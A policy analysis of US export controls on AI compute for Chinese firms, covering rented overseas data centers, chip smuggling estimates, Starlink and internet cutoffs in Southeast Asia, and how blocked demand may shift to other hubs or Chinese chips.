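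DVB's *Myanmar civil society groups urge SpaceX to halt Starlink shutdowns* (2026) reports that in July a coalition of 255 civil society groups wrote to SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, that the cuts had affected over 13 million people. About that many people rely on Starlink in total, so probably far fewer lost access. If a fifth of terminals were cut off and users were spread evenly among all terminals, about 2.6 million people would have lost access, still many times the number of scammers.

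SpaceX has told some aid workers that it is acting under pressure from Washington to cut off the scam centers. It also changed its general terms so that, from August 17, 2026, a terminal on an ordinary roaming plan works for only 30 days in a row outside its country of registration. The gangs can afford the more expensive plan that allows longer use, but most villages cannot. Su Mon Thazin Aung of the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute reports in Fulcrum's *The Humanitarian Costs of Starlink’s Policy* that people in Myanmar expected the gangs to have switched already.

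Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?* recommends a narrower method, in which SpaceX would regularly work with investigators to find and disable terminals at known compounds. This work would be constant because the gangs move and smuggle in new terminals. Most civilians would keep their access, though some who live close to the compounds might lose it. The US State Department says it wants to preserve access for legitimate users. Aid groups have heard rumors of a list of approved users, but nobody seems to know how to get on it.

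### Thailand's order on Cambodia

In June 2025, during a border dispute with Cambodia, Thailand's regulator ordered Thai operators to stop providing internet service to all of Cambodia, citing the fight against scam centers. Fourteen Thai companies were offering broadband there, according to Developing Telecoms' *Thailand's NBTC orders telcos to cut internet services to Cambodia*. These were known companies that the regulator could order to stop, unlike the people laying cables to Myawaddy.

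The Nation Thailand's *Thai-Cambodian border tensions lead to internet disruptions in some areas* (2025) reports that the Cambodian government voluntarily cut off electricity and internet supplies from Thailand that same month. A threat to withdraw a service has little effect on a government prepared to do without it, and Cambodia could turn to other suppliers.

Thai authorities still had to check whether Thai companies obeyed the order. On January 22, 2026, Thai soldiers, police and officials from the regulator inspected a house near the border where private companies rented space for server cabinets. They found that one company was still sending internet signals to the Cambodian town of Poipet, according to The Nation Thailand's *Burapha Force checks illegal internet links to Poipet* (2026). The investigation began after online fraud against Thai victims was traced to internet addresses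 routed through Thailand.

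## How much access gets through hubs

Rented computing power is harder to measure than activity in the scam compounds, because a data center looks the same from above whoever its customers are. Cloud providers don't publish how much they rent to Chinese companies and apparently don't tell the US government either, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post in The Substrate.

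Outside estimates agree fairly well that, just before the November rule, Chinese companies were renting computing power abroad equivalent to about 1 million to 1.2 million H100s. Smugglers may have brought the equivalent of another 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, but the true figure could be less than half or more than twice that.

### Five kinds of access

Chinese companies get the use of controlled chips in five ways, and the November rule affects them differently.

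| Kind of access | Before November 19, 2026 | Since then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open rental by a Chinese-owned company | Lawful under the usual reading of the rules | Needs a license above 12 million TPP |
| Purchase by a subsidiary in a hub | Needed a license since November 2023 | Still needs a license |
| Rental below the limit | No limit existed | Lawful in most cases |
| Rental by a company that conceals its Chinese owner | Seldom worth the trouble, since open rental was lawful | Needs a license above the limit, but BIS has to discover the owner first |
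| Smuggling into China | Illegal | Illegal |

Open rental was probably the largest of the five in 2026. In May the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, found that Chinese customers had reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia under five- to seven-year contracts.

Purchases by subsidiaries are probably small. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned all the applications without acting on them. The ChinaTalk newsletter article *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* calculates that these chips would have roughly doubled the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

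Rental below the limit cannot replace what Chinese companies rent today. A data center may rent restricted companies up to 757 H100s without a license, so replacing 1.2 million H100s would take almost 1,600 data centers. Even if all 775 foreign data center projects that Richardson and colleagues counted rented out that many, they would supply fewer than 590,000 H100s.

Access through concealed ownership is the kind most likely to grow. Industry insiders cited in Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* say Chinese AI companies are already looking for access to American and European data centers through local companies without obvious ties to China. They consider this risky and expect the Chinese companies to have trouble finding clusters big enough to train new models.

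Nobody has published an estimate of concealed rental, but figures from the investment bank Natixis show how much could exist. The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* reports that Natixis linked 32 percent of the data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia to China through known owners and tenants. The bank could not identify the users of nearly a third of the capacity, and if they were all Chinese, the share would be 63 percent. Most of these unidentified tenants are probably ordinary businesses, and the figures cover all data centers, including many without AI chips. For Malaysia and Thailand, the linked share is above 45 percent, which supports the industry's estimate that about half of Malaysia's capacity serves the Chinese market.

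### Estimates of rented computing power

Analysts add up different chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by an H100's. A B200 counts as about 2.5, and an H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China, as 0.15.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, estimated a range of sizes for each known or suspected overseas cluster. The biggest unknown was a cluster in Johor that involves ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. ChinaTalk then added a multiplier for undiscovered rentals and ran a simulation that repeatedly picked random values from all these ranges. The median result was 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a likely range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

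In an October study, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, counted Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services as sources of China's computing power. It put rented computing power at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on the study.

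*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that renting could increase China's computing power by at least 60 percent in 2026. According to a footnote, this percentage assumes 670,000 rented H100-equivalents, a figure from the Substrate post.

| Estimate | Rented (H100-equivalents) | All other Chinese computing power | Rented share of the total | Increase from renting |
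| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 million | 1.8 million | 36% | 57% |
| IAPS, 2026 | 0.67 million | 1.1 million | 38% | 60% |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 1 million | 3.6 million | 22% | 28% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | 1.2 million | 4.8 million | 20% | 25% |
| Institute for Progress, end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 6 million | 32% | 47% |

The IAPS figure for other computing power and ChinaTalk's November figure follow from the percentages each source gives. The Business Times, which also cites the Institute for Progress, reports 23 percent for 2026 and the same 32 percent for 2027.

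IAPS's "at least 60 percent more" nearly matches ChinaTalk's "more than a third" in April, because IAPS compares rented chips with the rest of China's computing power and ChinaTalk compares them with the total. The later shares are much lower because estimates of the rest rose from 1.8 million in April to 4.8 million in November. China added chips in those months, but ChinaTalk also built a new model, so the fall from 36 to 20 percent is weak evidence that Chinese companies came to depend less on renting.

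The rest of China's computing power is hard to count too. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) found in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. ChinaTalk tried to check its April total in a second article by estimating how much computing power Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and again arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk described much of this work as guessing and acknowledged that both articles could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

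**Ownership and use.** A chip that ByteDance rents in Johor belongs to somebody else, so counts by owner leave it out of China's total. *AI Chip Owners*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, is one such count. Customs data also leave the chip out. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. ChinaTalk's April total for China was 14 percent with rented chips and 9 percent without them, so much of the apparent disagreement over China's share is about whether to count rentals.

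A chip's speed on 8-bit numbers is a fair measure of its usefulness for training, but a poorer one for answering users' questions, where memory matters more. According to ChinaTalk, the H20 may even be better than the H100 for that work. Rented chips also tend to sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones, so ChinaTalk's November estimate attributes to rented chips a third of the computing power China can use to train the most advanced models, compared with a fifth of the total. In April, ChinaTalk had doubted that distant chips were much use for large training runs.

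**Contracts.** Customers may never get to use the chips in an announced lease. In early November, after American officials raised concerns, Oracle canceled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent. If those were B300s, they would have provided about 340,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of all the computing power Chinese companies were renting.

Southeast Asia hosts about two-thirds of the rented total in the Institute for Progress estimate, and the rest includes deals in Japan. Using Epoch AI's data on individual sites, ChinaTalk finds that three data centers in Johor hold about 94 percent of the overseas computing power at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Their true share is probably lower, because small rentals at little-known providers are the hardest to track.

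The forecast for 2027 dates from October, before BIS issued its rule, so it is a useful estimate of what would have happened without the rule. If Chinese companies still rent a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, the rule will, by this forecast, have kept them from renting another 1.8 million, even though it will seem to have achieved nothing.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most detailed public estimate of smuggling. It starts from indictments and press investigations alleging that about 282,000 H100-equivalents left legitimate supply chains or went missing. Almost 90 percent of that number comes from two cases, the Supermicro servers that American prosecutors say went to a front company and Megaspeed's chips. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it cataloged the company's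 equipment.

Some allegations may be false, and some missing chips may never have reached China. On the other hand, much smuggling never becomes public. Epoch AI adjusts for both, roughly as follows:

smuggled chips ≈ alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that became public

If half of the alleged chips reached China and a quarter of all smuggling became public, the estimate is about 560,000. It rises to 1.4 million if only a tenth became public and falls to 176,000 if four-fifths did. Epoch AI's simulation produced a middle value of 530,000 and a similar range. The simulation assumes that about a quarter of smuggling becomes public, based on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not closely resemble chip smuggling.

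Epoch AI also estimated the market inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the chips each one sells, which gave about 700,000. Combining the two results gave the 660,000, with a likely range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Some of the same chips are probably counted in both results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The other published estimates aren't independent either. Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from a 2024 estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who put the smuggled total that year at about 140,000 chips. ChinaTalk added 312,000 for 2025 to that figure and got 452,000. News of the Supermicro case alone raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

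Trade statistics provide a check that does not depend on anyone getting caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per H100-equivalent in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a bit more than a quarter of Epoch AI's total. Part of the difference may be innocent, because importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going next. A server made in Malaysia and shipped through Hong Kong could therefore be counted as an import from Malaysia in China's data but not as an export to China in Malaysia's.

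Documented cases are tiny by comparison. The research group C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. Malaysian customs has linked five cases to one syndicate, with seizures worth more than 100 million ringgit (roughly $25 million), according to The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*. These cases show that smuggling happens, but they can't be used to estimate the total because the count rises when inspectors work harder.

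The overlap between the rented and smuggled totals is also hard to estimate. Megaspeed may have supplied both chips that Alibaba rented in Malaysia and chips that left Malaysia for Shanghai, and analysts cannot always tell which happened to a given chip. An analysis of finished models by Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, suggests that six leading models from four Chinese companies bear traces of training on Blackwell chips. Those traces are evidence of access, but they do not show whether the chips were rented or smuggled, or how many the companies used.

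### What can be counted for AI models

Suppliers can count the accounts they close and the exchanges those accounts made. Anthropic's disclosures about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Alibaba add up to at least 44.8 million exchanges through roughly 49,000 accounts. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Anthropic said in September 2026 it had disrupted further distillation, which it attributed to several developers including Zhipu and Moonshot. OpenAI described an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of that effort to people associated with Moonshot.

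These figures measure only the abuse that companies caught. If Anthropic closes twice as many accounts next year, abuse may have doubled or Anthropic may have become better at detecting it. Epoch AI could compare chips leaving the supply chain with chips on sale in China, but for model accounts the supplier is usually the only source of data. Ordinary use by Chinese-owned companies is easier to count, since OpenAI and Google know what they sell to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. However, they have no duty to publish it, and even suppliers cannot count the people behind a reseller's account.

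The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a developer learned from them. A million answers to difficult programming problems may improve a model more than ten million short conversations.

Some analysts have therefore tried to infer the effect from the models themselves. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, summarizes an Institute for Progress calculation that the American advantage in training compute, about 16 to 1, should put American models around 13 months ahead. The actual lead is about 6.5 months, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation. But the calculation leaves out other factors, including better algorithms and published research, so their effects are counted as distillation. If analysts have underestimated smuggled or rented chips, the effect of the uncounted chips is included too. Moonshot says the gains in its Kimi K3 model came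 from changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation.

### How much the November rule may stop

ChinaTalk's November article identifies three things that determine how much rented computing power the rule will stop: how much of it the rule covers, how many licenses BIS approves, and how much leaks. As a rough formula:

share stopped = share covered × (1 − share licensed) × (1 − share leaked)

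If the rule covers 95 percent of the 1.2 million H100-equivalents, BIS licenses a fifth of that, and a quarter of the rest continues under concealed ownership, the rule would stop 57 percent and leave about 516,000 in use. ChinaTalk estimates that every ten percentage points stopped would delay the growth of China's most advanced computing power by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028, so the delay in this example would be about six months.

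The exception for recommender systems could let a large part of the rental in Johor continue without a license if BIS accepted that one customer uses most of its rented computing power only to choose which videos to show. That customer, a technology company with a leading short-video platform, provides 69 percent of the revenue of DayOne, which runs the two largest of the Johor sites. ChinaTalk believes the customer is ByteDance.

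The rule has already affected new supply. Bankers are reconsidering loans for Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that planned to buy Nvidia chips to serve ByteDance. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Neither development is evidence that any Chinese company has stopped using the chips it already rents, and existing services may continue until February 17, 2027.

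### Telling a real fall from new names

The number of openly Chinese tenants in hubs will almost certainly fall after February. Some will have left, but others may have come back as companies with no visible connection to China. Observers can compare several kinds of evidence to tell these cases apart.

License filings are the most direct evidence. BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year. If rental is as concentrated as Epoch AI's data suggest, a handful of applications from Johor should cover most of it. BIS does not normally publish individual applications, but Congress can ask for them, and a House disclosure revealed the ByteDance and Alibaba applications. If the operators of the large sites file nothing, they should be able to say which customers replaced the Chinese ones. Many filings would not show that rental had fallen, since BIS may grant the licenses.

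Utilization, the share of time that customers are using the chips, shows whether those replacements exist. Natixis cites a model in which a B200 cluster financed mostly with debt has to be rented out about 80 percent of the time to cover its monthly costs. An operator that really loses its main tenant should have idle chips, falling revenue or trouble with its lenders until it finds another. One Singapore-based group told the Financial Times that it is "difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the US", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. A large site that stays full when its main tenant leaves therefore deserves a closer look. American AI companies are short of computing power and could legitimately fill it, but they would be well-known customers with an obvious use for the chips. A newly registered company that takes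 over thousands of chips in the month a Chinese tenant leaves is more suspicious.

Rental prices help show whether Chinese demand has left the hubs. If Chinese customers leave, prices in Southeast Asia should fall relative to prices in the United States, and the same hardware should become more expensive in China. If those customers are only using different names, prices in the hubs should barely move. Hardware already sells for far more in China, where a rack of B300s that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly fetched $2.8 million in October. That gap could widen because smuggling has become harder or because Chinese demand has grown, so it is more informative alongside rents in the hubs. The surcharge for Chinese customers is also worth tracking. One proposal would have had Moonshot pay 30 to 50 percent more upfront than a non-Chinese company, which also gives a restricted company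 a financial reason to hide its owner.

Comparing the number of chips shipped to a hub with the number installed there is a test for smuggling. If a hub imports 100,000 chips in a year and its data centers install 70,000, the other 30,000 need explaining. Warehouse stocks and construction delays explain some gaps, so a gap that lasts several quarters is stronger evidence than one that appears in a single month. Customs figures are a crude measure of shipments. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $1.87 billion in March 2025, Tom's Hardware reported, but that category covers more than AI servers. Nvidia has better data because it now requires Southeast Asian providers that want to become official partners to use its Fleet Intelligence tracking software.

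Serial numbers can be used to trace an individual rack to the customer that received it. In November 2026 Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, traced a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer that had received it as a sample in late 2025 and had signed an agreement not to resell it to restricted destinations. Gigabyte checked only after the rack had turned up in China. Johari, Malaysia's trade minister, has asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share its customer checks, which would let his officials look for missing racks themselves.

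## Where blocked demand goes

If the November rule cuts off half or more of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, those companies will look for replacements. A developer that can rent the same chips in another country loses little more than the cost of moving, while one that has to wait for Chinese chips may lose months. Some of the demand will disappear. Sources in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow, and one expects Tencent to spend less in 2027 than in 2026.

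### Other hubs and American clouds

Moving training to a hub used to be easy. After the United States restricted H20 sales to China in April 2025, Chinese companies steadily increased their training in Southeast Asia, where they got better chips than the H20, according to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). But they may not take private data out of China, so they still had to customize models for Chinese clients there.

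Moving from one hub to another now achieves much less, because the data center control applies in every foreign country. Before the rule came out, Moonshot was in talks with at least one European data center, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. It wanted clusters of 8,000 or more Nvidia Blackwell chips, mainly for answering users' requests. If those were B300s, a cluster of 8,000 would have 432 million TPP, 36 times the limit, and would cost about $42 million a month at the late November price. To stay below the limit, Moonshot would have to spread the chips over 37 unrelated data centers.

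Some lenders are already wary of hubs outside the five listed countries. One joined a $255 million loan for chips in Japan that the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu will use. That lender is now seeking legal opinions on the rule, according to The Business Times' "Data centre financing may hit the brakes".

Blocked demand could also move to the United States itself. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, describes two gaps in the rules on rented chips, one in third countries and one inside the United States. Tan warned in May that closing only the first would encourage Chinese companies to use the second, and in November BIS closed only the first. Oracle was reportedly already renting H100s in the United States to ByteDance in 2024, according to Engadget's *TikTok’s AI efforts reportedly exploit loopholes to use premium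 Nvidia chips*. Two small American providers had turned down similar business because it seemed to go against the spirit of the chip restrictions.

A Chinese company could use the same chips in Virginia as in Johor and send a finished model home, since BIS has repealed its control on model weights. But it might not find a willing supplier, because large American cloud companies are unlikely to risk serving Chinese companies, especially direct competitors, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. Tan thinks Chinese companies have mostly preferred third countries because Washington has more legal and practical ability to collect intelligence at home. The American option may also not last, and the consultancy Capital Economics expects Congress to use the defense bill due in December to further limit remote access.

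A Chinese company can also own the American supplier. CBS News found that RiCloud AI of San Jose, whose parent company is in Shenzhen, is on Nvidia's list of preferred partners, according to Outlook India's *How Nvidia Chips Reach Firms With Chinese Ownership Despite US Curbs*. This year RiCloud agreed to lease 300 B300 servers to a Taiwanese company known mainly for importing whisky. If each server has the usual eight chips, the deal covers 2,400 chips. The US government has not accused RiCloud or its parent of wrongdoing.

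### Licensed H200s and Chinese chips

A licensed H200 would be the simplest replacement for a rented chip. It matches the H100's TPP, and a Chinese company could install it in its own data center in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened this route in January for the H200 and its equivalents, if they are also sold in the United States. But Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing has been blocking H200 imports at the border to protect Chinese chipmakers. In November Nvidia said it was "no longer shipping" the chip, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

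The remaining option is Chinese chips. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, and AsiaOne reports that the company may move up to half of its budget for renting and buying Nvidia hardware to domestic suppliers. Alibaba plans to spend more on its chip unit, T-Head, and ByteDance plans to spend more on its own chips while still buying from Huawei and Cambricon. None of the three has decided how much to move, because they do not yet know how strictly Washington will enforce the rule.

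Buyers who turn to Huawei may not be able to get as many chips as they want. Huawei had sold out of its Ascend 910C by August 2026, and domestic chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200 (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 of the newer Ascend 950PR in 2026, but Tom's Hardware expected that to fall short of demand and reported a price increase of about 20 percent (*Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*). Huawei has also raised the price of the 950DT, its version for training, by 60 percent, according to the business news site Inc. Russia.

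The November rule made the shortage worse by tightening the controls on foreign chip factories. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers, so they depend more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC has had trouble expanding, and it gets fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than TSMC does.

A rising market share can hide this shortage. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese chips to make up nearly 90 percent of AI chip sales in China in 2026, up from 45 percent in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. By another count in the same article, Chinese companies shipped about 1.6 million of the 4 million AI chips sold in China in 2025. If their shipments grow by 83 percent, as TrendForce expects for high-end chips, they will ship about 3 million in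 2026. If foreign chips make up the remaining tenth of sales, the total would be about 3.3 million, down from 4 million in 2025. The calculation is rough because the figures mix strong and weak chips and come from different sources, but it shows that Chinese chipmakers can dominate the market while buyers in China get fewer chips.

Chinese chips already work well for answering users' requests. Huawei's engineers worked with DeepSeek before it released its V4 model in April, and Huawei's main servers could run the model the day it came out. Training is harder because thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks. Leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still train on Nvidia chips, according to Inc. Russia. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, which could be a large test of training on Chinese hardware. Paul Triolo, a consultant at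 DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that 2027 will be "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs (Lin).

Companies can also combine the two kinds of chip. Suppose Northlake has 20,000 H100s in China and uses half for training and half for its chatbot. If it moves the chatbot to Huawei chips, it doubles its training capacity without importing anything. But it needs enough Huawei chips to handle the chatbot's traffic, and to train a single large model, its H100s have to be in one place or a few well-connected ones.

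Building more data centers in China does not solve a chip shortage. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on the day the rule took effect that the company could lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data center capacity. Data centers in China are also badly placed to serve customers outside the country, who may want faster responses or prefer to keep their data out of China. Alibaba and ByteDance use sites in Southeast Asia to serve these customers.

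| Alternative | Quality | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One large rental in another hub | Same chips | Needs a license |
| Many small rentals | Same chips, but poor for training | 37 separate sites for 8,000 B300s |
| Data center in the United States | Same chips | Reluctant suppliers, surveillance and a possible change in the law |
| Licensed H200s | As fast as an H100, but well behind Nvidia's newest chips | Beijing blocks imports, and Nvidia has stopped shipping |
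| Chinese chips | Good for running models, less proven for training | Shortage and rising prices |

### Replacing an American model

A customer that loses access to an American model can usually replace it faster. If Anthropic closes the account of Northlake's Singapore subsidiary because of its ownership, the subsidiary can open one with OpenAI, which accepts some Chinese-owned companies there. It would have to retest its software, since instructions written for one model often work less well with another. That might take days or weeks, depending on how much of its business runs on the model. This option would disappear only if OpenAI, Google and other American suppliers all adopted Anthropic's ownership rule.

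The subsidiary could still use an open-weight Chinese model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates from benchmark scores that the best of these, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3, 2026. By a different measure, the Institute for Progress put the American lead over China at about 6.5 months. Either gap matters little for summarizing documents or answering customers' emails, but it matters more to a company that competes on the quality of its software.

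Running an open-weight model takes few chips. At one byte per parameter, a model with 750 billion parameters, the size of the one underlying GLM-5.4 from the Chinese developer Z.AI, takes up about 750 gigabytes. A server with eight B300s has about 2,300 gigabytes of memory on its chips, enough for the model and many conversations at once. The server rents for about $42,000 a month at the late November price. Its 432,000 TPP is less than 4 percent of the limit, so Northlake's subsidiary could rent it in Singapore without triggering the data center control. A small user can instead pay a hosting company for each request.

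Washington could still restrict Chinese models. Charu Chanana, an investment strategist at Saxo, told The Straits Times that Chinese developers increasingly worry about this because their cheaper models have won American business users. A restriction could stop American companies from using the models, but Northlake would keep any weights it had already downloaded.

A developer that was distilling an American model has a harder problem, because it wanted to train on the answers of a model better than any it could download. It can use Kimi's answers instead, but its own model will learn mostly what Kimi can already do.

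Few researchers have measured what people do when they lose access to a model. The best evidence comes from Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in April 2023 after the data protection authority objected to its use of personal data. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose. A later study by the same economists, covering more than 36,000 programmers, found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

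The Italian results suggest that many users find a way around a block within days, though neither study shows which tools the programmers used afterwards. Customers have more good alternatives now than in 2023, so they have less reason to evade a block. Companies also need contracts and invoices, so using a false identity is riskier for them than for individuals. Some customers will still evade a block if they want a particular model, as Alibaba-linked operators did, according to Anthropic. Some scam gangs in Myanmar similarly found ways to keep using Starlink.

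### Data centers without Chinese tenants

When blocked demand moves elsewhere, it also leaves unused computing capacity in the hub. Data centers across Asia have started offering spare computing power to American buyers, according to Ronit Jain, chief executive of Liquid Compute, a New York startup building an exchange for computing capacity. He told Bloomberg that companies in the region with Chinese customers were "trying to broker it into the US", The Business Times reported, but he would not name the sellers or the buyers.

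On Liquid Compute's index, the price of renting a B300 fell 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The new rule probably explains some of the drop, but the price had begun to fall in October, before BIS announced the rule. The late November price was still 58 percent higher than the $4.55 of a year earlier. Much of the capacity that Chinese companies use may not come onto the market before the February deadline.

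A small drop in price can matter a great deal to an operator with debts. In the example that Natixis cites, the owner of a B200 cluster has to rent it out about 80 percent of the time to cover its costs. If costs stay the same, that share rises to 86 percent when rents fall by 7 percent, and to 100 percent when they fall by 20 percent. The credit rating agency Fitch expects that some operators may sacrifice profits by offering discounts to attract new customers, according to Free Press Journal's *US AI Chip Curbs Cloud Asia-Pacific Data Centre Boom*.

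Other customers could probably fill much of the space. The five listed countries have about 7 to 9 percent of the world's operating data center capacity, according to a DBS estimate in The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*. If about a third of that serves Chinese companies, as Natixis estimates for the four Southeast Asian countries, those companies use 2 or 3 percent of the world total. Digital Realty, an American operator, said it has to choose among the many companies that want its new 50-megawatt site in Singapore, and may favor those that can import chips more easily. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* reports that analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, think American cloud companies that cannot build fast enough at home may bring projects to Malaysia.

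The losses will therefore fall unevenly. A landlord that provides only space, power and cooling may have a long contract and can look for another tenant. A company that borrowed to buy chips for a Chinese customer is left with the debt and with chips whose rental value falls as newer ones arrive. Data center companies in the Asia-Pacific region have borrowed about $49 billion since 2023, often using customer contracts, and sometimes the chips themselves, as security. GMI Cloud wants to borrow $300 million for chips in Thailand that would serve Tencent. One proposed term would require it to repay the whole loan early if Tencent were added to an American restricted list.

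Several bankers told Bloomberg that they had put deals with Chinese customers on hold or decided not to take part, according to The Business Times. Analysts at the brokerage CGS International said Singapore could postpone its next round of data centers. Nvidia's reported pause in server shipments could delay even projects with no Chinese tenants. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said on November 27 that the government had not confirmed the pause, according to The Business Times' *Data centre giants in Singapore play down double whammy*.

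The damage to the wider economy looks small. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, expects Malaysia to lose the most in Southeast Asia, but even the bank's worst case would lower the country's 2027 growth by only 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times. Malaysia's economy grew by 5.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026. CIMB's scenario assumes that data centers are disrupted for six months and that a quarter of current construction is postponed. It does not cover a lasting loss of Chinese investment, which would cost more.

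### Whether controls push hubs toward Huawei

In September 2026, two months before the rule, Malaysia was leaning toward Huawei's Ascend 910C chip for a government AI project worth 2 billion ringgit (about $490 million). According to the Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*, this would be the first known case of a foreign government officially choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones. In 2025 the Trump administration had warned that using the 910C could violate American export rules.

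On November 18, two days after BIS announced the rule, Malaysia's communications regulator said the United States would provide $50 million for what appears to be the same project, possibly with American companies taking part. The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development* adds that Malaysia will choose the design and suppliers itself. Malaysia's interest in Huawei predates the rule, so the rule cannot have caused it, although older restrictions may have contributed.

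Critics of controls on rented chips worry that other buyers in the hubs will also turn to Chinese chips. A Malaysian operator that buys Nvidia chips now has to wait for a license and investigate its customers' owners, and Tan notes that these requirements may make Chinese chips more convenient. Southeast Asia's colocation market may grow 42 percent faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. If the region's operators switch to Chinese chips, they may also adopt Chinese technical standards and data rules.

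Supporters answer that hubs cannot switch to chips they cannot buy. Huawei cannot meet demand at home and has limited its deliveries abroad, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters report. The American warning about the 910C further deters companies that also depend on American suppliers.

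The critics also argue that the United States can use this pressure only once, and should save it until China's AI becomes more threatening. BIS can legally lift and reimpose a rule as often as it likes, but a second cut-off would hurt Tencent less once it has moved its budget to Chinese chips and its engineers have rewritten their software for them. Using the pressure now also risks retaliation. When the United States extended its controls to the subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies in 2025, China, which makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, restricted exports of rare earths.

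Supporters reply that this leverage was shrinking anyway. In May 2026, six months before the rule, Nvidia's chief executive said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. If Beijing intends to replace American chips whatever Washington does, waiting preserves little leverage. Ending rentals may give Washington more to bargain with, since a company that can rent B300s in Johor has little reason to want a licensed H200.

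The supporters are probably right about the hubs for 2027, because Huawei has so few chips to spare. The critics have a better case about China itself, where the largest companies began revising their budgets within two weeks of the rule. Even there, the rule's effect is hard to separate from that of Beijing's own policy. When Washington relaxed its control on the H200, Beijing kept the chip out. Earlier controls may have convinced Beijing never to depend on American chips again, or it might have protected its own chipmakers anyway.

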